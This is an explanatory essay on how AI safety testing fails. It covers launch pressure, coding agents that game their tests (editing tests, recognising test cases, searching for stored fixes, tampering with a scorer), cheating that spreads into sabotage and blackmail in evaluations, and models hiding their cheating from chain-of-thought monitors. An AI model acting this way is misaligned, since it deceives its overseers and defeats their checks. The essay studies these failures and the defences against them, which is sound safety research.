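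Robinson argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working but thought the company rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

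OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's complaint is about pace and culture, so it is better evidence that staff worked under pressure than that OpenAI cut any particular test.

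OpenAI had defended trial and error a few months earlier in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Running the old tests for longer would probably not have revealed these failures, which supports OpenAI's view that some problems appear only in use.

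The two sides differ mainly over how much damage a failure does before someone can correct it. Learning from mistakes works well when the mistakes are small and reversible, and Robinson argues that they are becoming less so. He cited OpenAI's failure to keep its AI under control during testing. In such a case the test itself causes the danger, so a longer test is safer only if the company can contain the model. The same applies to the monitoring meant to catch what tests miss. OpenAI looks for gaps in its monitoring by replaying recorded incidents, simulating attacks and auditing internal activity, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

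Rasmussen's work also suggests a problem with the nuclear comparison. He cited studies in which nuclear operators repeatedly modified their instructions, often for sensible reasons, and he thought layered defences tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. A company that copied the layers would also need a way to notice when one of them had stopped working.

### Making an evaluation harder to set aside

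If an evaluation is too slow, a company can start it earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment during research, testing and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

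A problem found during training is easier to act on because the company has not yet promised customers a launch date. The failures OpenAI discovered through internal use show that an early check can reveal problems that a later test would miss. But the model may change afterwards, so the company still has to repeat some tests on the final version under deadline pressure.

Automated tests make it easy to check for known problems after every change, which leaves experts more time to look for unknown ones. The tests cannot replace the experts, as the GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining automated tests with monitoring and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

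Extra testing time alone may achieve little. Rasmussen warned that people adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up. A company that adds two weeks of testing may use them for late changes to the model. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it. For an evaluation, that would mean deciding before the test which results will stop the launch and who can overrule that decision.

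Companies and their critics disagree about where in the organisation to put the people who have the authority to stop a launch. In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams to give safety a more direct role in launch decisions, according to The Next Web. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* objects that the head of the merged group reports to the chief research officer. Testers in such a group may have more influence over a model while it is being built but less independence when they want to stop its launch. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the company denied disbanding it. A list of the launches that testers delayed or stopped would be better evidence of their power than either side's description of how the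 company is organised.

A company that grants exceptions too easily can require a written waiver that names the person responsible, gives a reason and expires on a fixed date. NASA's experience shows that this is not enough. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, the agency made the seals a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for each flight that followed, including Challenger's. Each waiver was written and covered a single flight, but renewal had become routine. An expiry date helps only if renewal requires new evidence and a comparison with the original standard, preferably by someone who did not approve the last waiver. AI companies don't routinely publish their waivers, so there is little evidence about how well such rules work for them.

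Outside reviewers feel less pressure from a company's deadline, unless the company imposes it on them. An outside group with three days and limited access may do worse than employees with three weeks. Reviewers also need the right to publish what they find, and employees need protection if they report that a launch went ahead against their advice.

Only an outside body can stop a company from rewriting a rule at will. When the Financial Times story appeared, companies had made voluntary commitments to the American and British governments, but no binding global rules on safety testing existed, as The Decoder pointed out. The European Union's AI Act has since required companies to evaluate their most powerful models for serious risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to explain any significant change to it within 30 days.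 They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

These duties also apply to competitors, so a company that tests properly is at less of a disadvantage against one that would prefer not to. They are too recent for anyone to know whether they have improved testing. A company in California still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it explains why, and a company can meet the deadline for the report without testing thoroughly.

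## AI agents that pass tests without doing the task

Even a company that gives its evaluations enough time will learn little from them if a model can pass without doing the work. This behavior, called reward hacking, also affects what models learn, because developers train coding agents on much the same kind of tests that they use to evaluate them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup. The agent gets a description of a fault in a software project and a copy of the project from before someone fixed it. When the agent finishes, a program runs tests on the result, and the agent earns the reward if the tests pass.

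### How training can reward a shortcut

A test is a proxy because it checks only a few cases, and the developer wants software that works in all of them. Two programs that pass the same tests get the same reward, even if only one of them works. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, whether or not the passing programs work.

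Models are especially likely to learn shortcuts from difficult problems. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at problems that it solves only 2% of the time when it works honestly. It tries a shortcut in 50 attempts, and half of the shortcuts pass. The other 950 attempts produce 19 honest passes, so shortcuts make up 25 of the 44 rewarded attempts, or 57%. If the model's honest attempts succeeded 80% of the time, the same 25 shortcuts would make up only 3% of the passes.

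### One function and three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Three tests check that the function returns true for 2024 and false for 2023 and 1900.

A leap-year function that answers yes for 2024 and no for every other year passes all three tests but is wrong about 2028. A function by a programmer who forgot that years divisible by 400 are leap years also passes all three and is wrong about 2000. Both cases show that the tests are too weak, but the programmer made an honest mistake, whereas the first function circumvents the tests. Adding 2000 to the tests would catch both functions, unless the agent that wrote the first one can see the new test and adds 2000 to its list of leap years.

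A suspicious pass can reveal other problems too, which need different repairs.

| What the pass reveals | Example in the leap-year task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept wrong solutions | The function recognises 2024 and answers no for every other year | Test years that the agent has not seen |
| The tests reject right solutions | The tests require a function name that the task never mentions, and the agent passes by recalling it from training | Test only what the task asks for |
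| The task is impossible or contradicts its instructions | A test expects 1900 to be a leap year, and the agent makes an exception for it | Correct the test and let the agent report such faults |
| The agent can reach the grader | The agent changes the expected answer in a test it failed | Keep the tests and the scoring out of the agent's reach |
| The model is disposed to cheat | The agent searches for a stored answer although the tests are sound | Change the training |

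Only the last row describes a sound control, in terms of the five explanations of circumvention given earlier.

### Benchmarks that fail correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real projects, shows how hard it is to write good tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024 after three software engineers independently checked each problem. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

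OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required details of one particular solution, and 18.8% had tests that checked for features the description did not mention. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so many correct solutions failed. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that o3 did not solve consistently. Still, the 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty.

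The other reason was that models had seen the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A model that remembers an answer is not necessarily trying to cheat, and Gui counts such recall as honest. But when tests reject most correct solutions, a high score may mainly show that a model remembers the accepted one.

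Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Other audits, which Gui summarises, found that agents could access the answers during the test. In 2025, people reported that agents on SWE-bench were reading later versions of the project, which contained the fix. The coding-tool company Cursor found that one frontier model had retrieved the existing fix for most of the problems it solved. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project's history and the web. BenchJack, a 2026 auditing project, found exploitable flaws in nearly every agent benchmark it examined. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but people have since documented agents reading later versions of the project there too.

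### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent that passed a test cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took problems from two existing benchmarks and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in one test. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same case. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test is wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any pass breaks the instructions.

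The benchmark has 349 problems from SWE-bench, which involve large projects, and 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. The researchers removed any SWE-bench problem where the original repair or the unchanged program passed the altered tests. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times.

On the large projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off problems and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting problems and o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

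The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting problems from large projects, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote programs that recognised a particular test, changed how two values were compared, or gave different answers to the same question at different times. Preventing agents from editing tests would therefore stop most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but much less of it by GPT-5 and o3.

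The researchers then changed the instructions and the procedure to see which changes reduced cheating. The figures below are for the conflicting problems.

| Change | Model | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
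| Strict instructions, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| One submission instead of several, large projects | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, but it couldn't do both. An agent that chose to pass the tests broke one instruction to obey another, so the 92% is weak evidence of GPT-5's willingness to cheat. Under the strict instructions, which removed that ambiguity, GPT-5 almost always complied on short problems but still cheated more than half the time on large projects.

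Some agents may have cheated because they had no legitimate way to end the task early. In the main experiment, agents had to complete a fixed number of turns and received an error message each time the tests failed. An agent that stopped and explained the problem, as its instructions required, still had turns to complete. When agents could end the task by reporting a fault, GPT-5 and o3 usually stopped cheating. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, so its absence explains that model's behaviour much less well.

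These rates apply to impossible tasks, and agents may cheat less when they can succeed honestly. The rates also count only successful cheating, which may be why the researchers found more cheating on problems whose original versions were easy. An agent has to understand a complicated project before it can fool the tests, so some agents may have tried to cheat on the harder ones and failed.

### When o3 could see the scorer

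METR, a research group that tests AI models, found reward hacking on tasks that could be solved honestly. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, and on one task it cheated in every run. Agents could see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit and may have led them to try. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agent ran on different software.

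In one case, METR asked for a fast program, and o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scorer had already calculated and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no all ten times, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the request. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. The strict instructions in ImpossibleBench may have worked better because they specified what the agent should do instead of cheating, but the tasks also differed.

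METR had previously paid people to do its tasks, paying more for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The model received no reward for its score in these evaluations, so METR interprets the cheating as a habit learned in training. METR probably missed some cases, because each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

### Searching for answers that are not there

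Outsiders have published few cheating rates for the models of late 2026. Gui provides some by testing whether agents look for an existing solution when none is available. He gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects, and ran each model three times on each task. He removed every later version of the project from the agent's environment and blocked internet access. The agents could read files but not change them.

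Nearly every model searched anyway. Agents usually worked on the problem first and searched when they got stuck. They looked for later versions of the project, then for deleted material in its stored history, and sometimes for copies elsewhere on the computer. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, two MiniMax models each searched on nine. Kimi K2.7 searched on only one, which involved a fault in how the program was built. Gui thinks inspecting installed software was reasonable for that task. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only on the same task out of all 20, so Gui considers its record clean.

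A task counts toward these figures if the model searched in any of its three runs, and Gui chose difficult tasks, so the figures overstate how often the models would search in everyday work. He did not test OpenAI's or Google's models, or Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos models.

Some of the searching may also have been innocent. Engineers often check whether someone else has already fixed a bug, and the instructions Gui describes did not forbid this. But in one run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark, which an engineer doing ordinary work would have no reason to think about. It also reasoned that the fix might still be stored somewhere in the project, and then looked for it in several places.

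METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports one case from that study in which an Anthropic agent cheated after a programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds. One case can't show how often such instructions fail, but it shows that they could still fail in 2026.

### Cheating that spreads, and permission that contains it

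Learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The company told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, then trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). In unrelated evaluations, models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

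The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the tests, but its behaviour elsewhere did not get worse.

One explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns from the reward. A model rewarded for shortcuts that the prompt forbids learns to disregard what its developers want as well as to take shortcuts, whereas taking a shortcut that the prompt allows is consistent with obedience. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Inoculation Prompting* that requesting an unwanted behaviour during training keeps a model from learning to do it unasked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as cutting the link between the faulty part of the reward and the model's behaviour in use.

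Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and by the end it cheated almost every time. They then scored its misconduct in various scenarios, including some where it could frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than before, while those that had permission to cheat misbehaved about as much as models that never learned to cheat.

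The effect does not always appear. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models. The models regularly learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but they did not consistently go on to wider misconduct. Giving models permission to cheat brought no clear benefit, and models trained with such prompts showed the most misconduct in two of the evaluations. However, this part of the study used only one small model, and the training setting may itself have limited wider misconduct.

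Permission to cheat during training is also less reliable at preventing the cheating itself once training is over. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the permissive instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with permission still cheated in about 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the prompt. Without any remedy, the rate was 49.8% under the training prompt.

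The model also retains the unwanted behaviour it learned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt similar to the training prompt could easily bring the behaviour back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which even a prompt with the opposite meaning brought it back if the form was similar. It also cites evidence that part of the benefit comes from training with any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. The explanation about obedience may therefore be incomplete.

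Still, these results suggest that the instruction is part of the control and that developers should choose it together with the test. A ban on cheating may do harm if training rewards the model for breaking it. A company that forbids staff to bypass a machine guard, but sets targets they can only meet by bypassing it, may teach them that its other rules do not matter. Permitting the cheating limits this damage but does not fix the test, and the model may spend its training learning to cheat instead of learning to program.

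The timing of the permission also matters. Jose and Stastny gave it in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, the model behaved worse than models not trained on the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Developers who relied on the model's answers would have thought the method had worked.

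In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had mistaken routine instructions for permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### A bad test or a bad disposition

Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking mainly shows that the test is bad or that the model is disposed to cheat. They can separate these explanations by changing either the test or the model and keeping the other the same.

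Testing the same model under a changed setup can sometimes give strong evidence that the original test was at fault. When GPT-5 could report a faulty task, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, so most of its cheating depended on how the researchers had set up the task. The remaining 9% is better evidence of a disposition to cheat, since the model had clear instructions and could have reported the fault instead.

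Gui instead gave different models the same tasks and tools, so differences in how much they searched must come from the models. Those differences don't necessarily reflect willingness to cheat. Agents tended to search when they got stuck, so a model that was better at programming would search less even if it was equally willing to cheat. A fairer test would compare models that honestly solve the same problems about equally often.

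Comparing a model before and after a stage of training helps to show where a disposition comes from. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The models were tested on eight kinds of task, only some of which involved programming. In one, an agent had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The agent could report the empty file or invent a summary, which the scoring program would accept.

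Reinforcement learning increased cheating by 32% to 170%, depending on the pair of models. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn to cheat from faulty coding tests in training and then cheat in other tasks too. But some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

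Jose and Stastny's experiment comes closest to settling whether the loopholes caused the change in disposition, because they also trained the same model on a version of the coding tasks with every known loophole closed. Those models did not learn to cheat, and their misconduct elsewhere did not increase, so the loopholes did cause the change, at least for that model. A bad disposition can therefore come from bad tests that the model was trained on earlier. In that case, fixing the tests will not correct the current model, and a developer has to fix them before training the next one.

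### Hidden tests, protected graders and a way to say no

The most direct way to fix tests that accept wrong solutions is to hide some of the tests from the agent. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes came from programs that happened to be general enough to satisfy the altered test. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems, since tests help a programmer find mistakes.

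Developers can keep some of that benefit by showing the agent one set of tests and scoring it on another. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) let agents see tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The researchers interpret the gap as reward hacking. Some of it could also come from honest mistakes, like that of the programmer who forgot the rule about 400, so the gap is better evidence that the visible tests were too weak than that the agents meant to exploit them.

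If agents need to see the tests, developers can still prevent agents from changing them. Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but restored the originals before scoring. The agents solved ordinary problems about as well as before. The restriction worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing programs that recognised a test. Developers also need to remove stored answers from the agent's environment, as Gui did. His agents still searched but found nothing, so searching could not raise their scores.

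A second model can look for cheating that gets past these measures. In ImpossibleBench, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 passed a faulty test by making a program prefer an outdated setting that the task said to replace. It explained the change as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted this. METR would rather have developers use monitors to find loopholes and close them than to punish the model, since punishment may teach it to hide its cheating.

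Telling agents to skip any task they cannot solve can help when the task itself is faulty. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave this instruction to agents asked to summarize an article from an empty file, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still invented one 7% of the time. The instruction worked less well on coding problems with an incorrect test. An empty file makes it clear that the task is impossible, but a failed test may leave it unclear whether the test or the agent's program is wrong.

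Agents might also use the option to report a task as impossible to avoid difficult work. Zhong and colleagues found that offering this option reduced success on ordinary problems only slightly, but they did not train the agents with it. If training rewards only passes, an honest report scores the same as a failure, so the model does not learn to make one. Rewarding every report would instead teach the model to give up on tasks it could solve. Developers could avoid both problems by planting some impossible tasks among the ordinary ones and rewarding reports only on those, since they know those reports are correct.

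## How penalties and secrecy destroy the evidence

METR worries that punishing a model for cheating may teach it to hide the cheating, and the same worry applies to people. When an organisation penalises the circumventions it can see, people may stop circumventing the control or may hide their circumventions, and the recorded number falls in both cases.

### One count, three explanations

What an organisation observes depends on two quantities:

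*observed rate = true rate × chance of detection*

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees carry files on unencrypted memory sticks, and spot checks catch half of them. The company then starts suspending everyone it catches, and the next year it catches 50 people instead of 100. At least three changes could explain the drop.

| | True rate | Chance of detection | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
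| Before the suspensions | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| After: half the users stopped | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| After: nobody stopped, but people hid the sticks | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| After: more people used sticks and hid them well | 25% | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the observed rate halves while the true rate rises by a quarter. Managers who see only the observed rate will probably credit the suspensions whichever row is true. To find out which row is true, they need a measure unconnected to the penalty, such as an anonymous survey.

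Whether people stop breaking a rule or hide it depends on the burden of each option. Suppose an employee can send a file in 10 minutes by the approved method or in 2 with a banned USB stick, and dreads a suspension as much as losing 30 minutes. If using the stick openly carries a 50% chance of detection, its burden is 2 + 15 = 17 minutes. Hiding the stick takes 3 more minutes but cuts the chance of detection to 10%, for a burden of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 minutes, so the employee will hide it. Doubling the penalty would raise the burden of hiding to 11 minutes and make the employee comply, but so would shortening the approved method to 7 minutes.

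### Penalising what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use monitors to search this text for signs of cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model during training when a monitor found such signs. According to the summary in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, this can produce reasoning that contains bad behaviour the monitor cannot detect.

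Suppose a model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating. On a hard problem, honest attempts might pass 20% of the time and earn 0.2 points on average. Cheating earns 0 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. Training will therefore favour silent cheating over honest work, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

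*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises* reports a similar result in two small open models. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with leaked hints, told them to ignore the hints, and rewarded them for using the hints anyway. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed this, the models used the hints nearly all the time and the monitor flagged almost nothing. In some runs, the concealment carried over to kinds of question not used in training. These experiments show that concealment can happen, but not how common it is in commercial models. The models could also cheat easily on these questions without any reasoning, and concealment may be harder when a model has to work out a complicated plan in writing.

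Google found evidence of concealment in a training run that it had not designed as an experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

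If hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the 126, leaving about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, much less than the terms did, so a developer who counted the terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

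In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, made them rarer. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues, and the quoted passage gives no matching figure for the comparable run. The original run was also small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures don't show how much Gemini 4 conceals.

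Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that penalising only a model's answers can affect its reasoning. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Innocent-looking reasoning also makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training strengthens both. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* found this effect in simple test environments, where a model penalised for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also left the cheating out of its reasoning. Google's comparable run suggests that the effect is not always large.

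Penalties don't always lead to concealment either. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites research on monitors that read a model's internal activity, where the outcome depended on how good the monitor was, how heavily training penalized what it detected, and how strongly training discouraged the model from changing in other ways. A low reading could therefore mean that the model has stopped cheating, but the reading alone can't establish this.

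### Rare admissions that training may remove

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally given graders access to a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did little damage. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that its measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant.

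Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But it described a kind of damage that OpenAI's measurements could miss. Suppose the model revealed a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without changing the rest of its reasoning. Researchers would then lose the few passages that mattered most, while OpenAI's overall measure stayed the same. Redwood put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

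Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in 8% of training episodes for three models, including Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents could also lead investigators to misjudge the bad behaviour they do see. If a model's reasoning leaves out the reason for an action, a deliberate violation may look like an honest mistake.

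### Confidential reports in aviation

Pilots who report their own violations might lose their licences, so an aviation regulator that relies on their reports has a strong reason to protect them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the collection of reports to NASA, which does not discipline pilots. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two separate protections.

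The main protection is confidentiality. Each report has a strip with the sender's name, which NASA stamps with the date and returns without keeping a copy. NASA also removes other details that could identify anyone. The FAA will not ask for these reports or use them to punish people, and it says nobody has breached their confidentiality under NASA's management. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. NASA bars its analysts from holding jobs with the FAA or airlines.

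The other protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. A pilot who can prove that they reported it to NASA within 10 days avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also not have been found in violation during the previous five years.

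Circumvention is deliberate, so this last condition excludes it. A pilot who knowingly skips a required check can still report it in confidence, but the report gives no immunity if the FAA finds out some other way. The condition prevents people from planning a violation and then filing a report to escape the penalty. An AI company that copied only this limited immunity would hear about developers who approved a dangerous command by mistake, but those who deliberately switched off the prompts would have little reason to come forward. Also offering confidentiality would give them a safer way to explain why they did it.

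Like other incident records, confidential reports lack a denominator, so they are more useful for discovering what goes wrong than for measuring how often.

### Blame and missing reports in hospitals

Auditors can estimate how often hospitals detect harm by finding harm independently and then checking whether the hospital knew about it. The inspector general of the US health department did this with harm it had identified in an earlier review of patients. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, says that half of these events were missing from the hospitals' own systems. According to TechTarget, the exact figure was 49%, compared with 86% in a 2012 report.

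So hospitals went from recording 14% of harmful events to 51%. If the true rate of harm had stayed the same, they would have recorded about 3.6 times as many events and looked much more dangerous. A manager who punished departments for high counts would have been punishing them for better reporting.

Fear of punishment explains only some of the missing reports. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that for 46% of the missed events, staff did not regard what happened as harm. Promising these staff immunity would make little difference, because they did not think they had anything to report.

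Healthcare staff often say that blame discourages reporting. A nurse interviewed for *Nursing Errors in Iranian Nurses* said, "If it is a punishment, no one will report the error." *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* cites a study of a hospital in Qatar where 76% of nurses felt their mistakes were held against them and only 34% of errors were reported. *Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province* concludes that blame leads staff to hide errors, and *Safety culture among operating room healthcare workers*, a Turkish study, cites earlier research with the same finding.

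Most of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which can show that people fear blame but not how many more errors they would report without it. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of staff at a Saudi cancer centre, 97 nurses said less blame would encourage reporting, the lowest number for any of the 11 suggestions. More nurses chose clear guidelines about what to report (114) and anonymous reporting (112). The differences are small, and anonymity also protects people from blame, but the results suggest that a hospital that stops punishing people also has to tell them what counts as an error.

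### Researchers who risk their accounts

AI companies ban users who try to obtain dangerous material, and a researcher testing a safeguard may send the same requests as an attacker. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety testing. This promise would have to depend on how researchers behave, since attackers could also claim to be doing research. In 2025, a group that included Longpre proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, programmes at each company to receive them, and a shared way to pass them to every developer affected.

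In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no reliable way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

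OpenAI and Anthropic paid for reports of jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons, but only from people they had accepted into their programmes. Participants had to sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. The agreements left it unclear whether a researcher could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Both companies judged the severity of reports themselves, using criteria researchers could not see.

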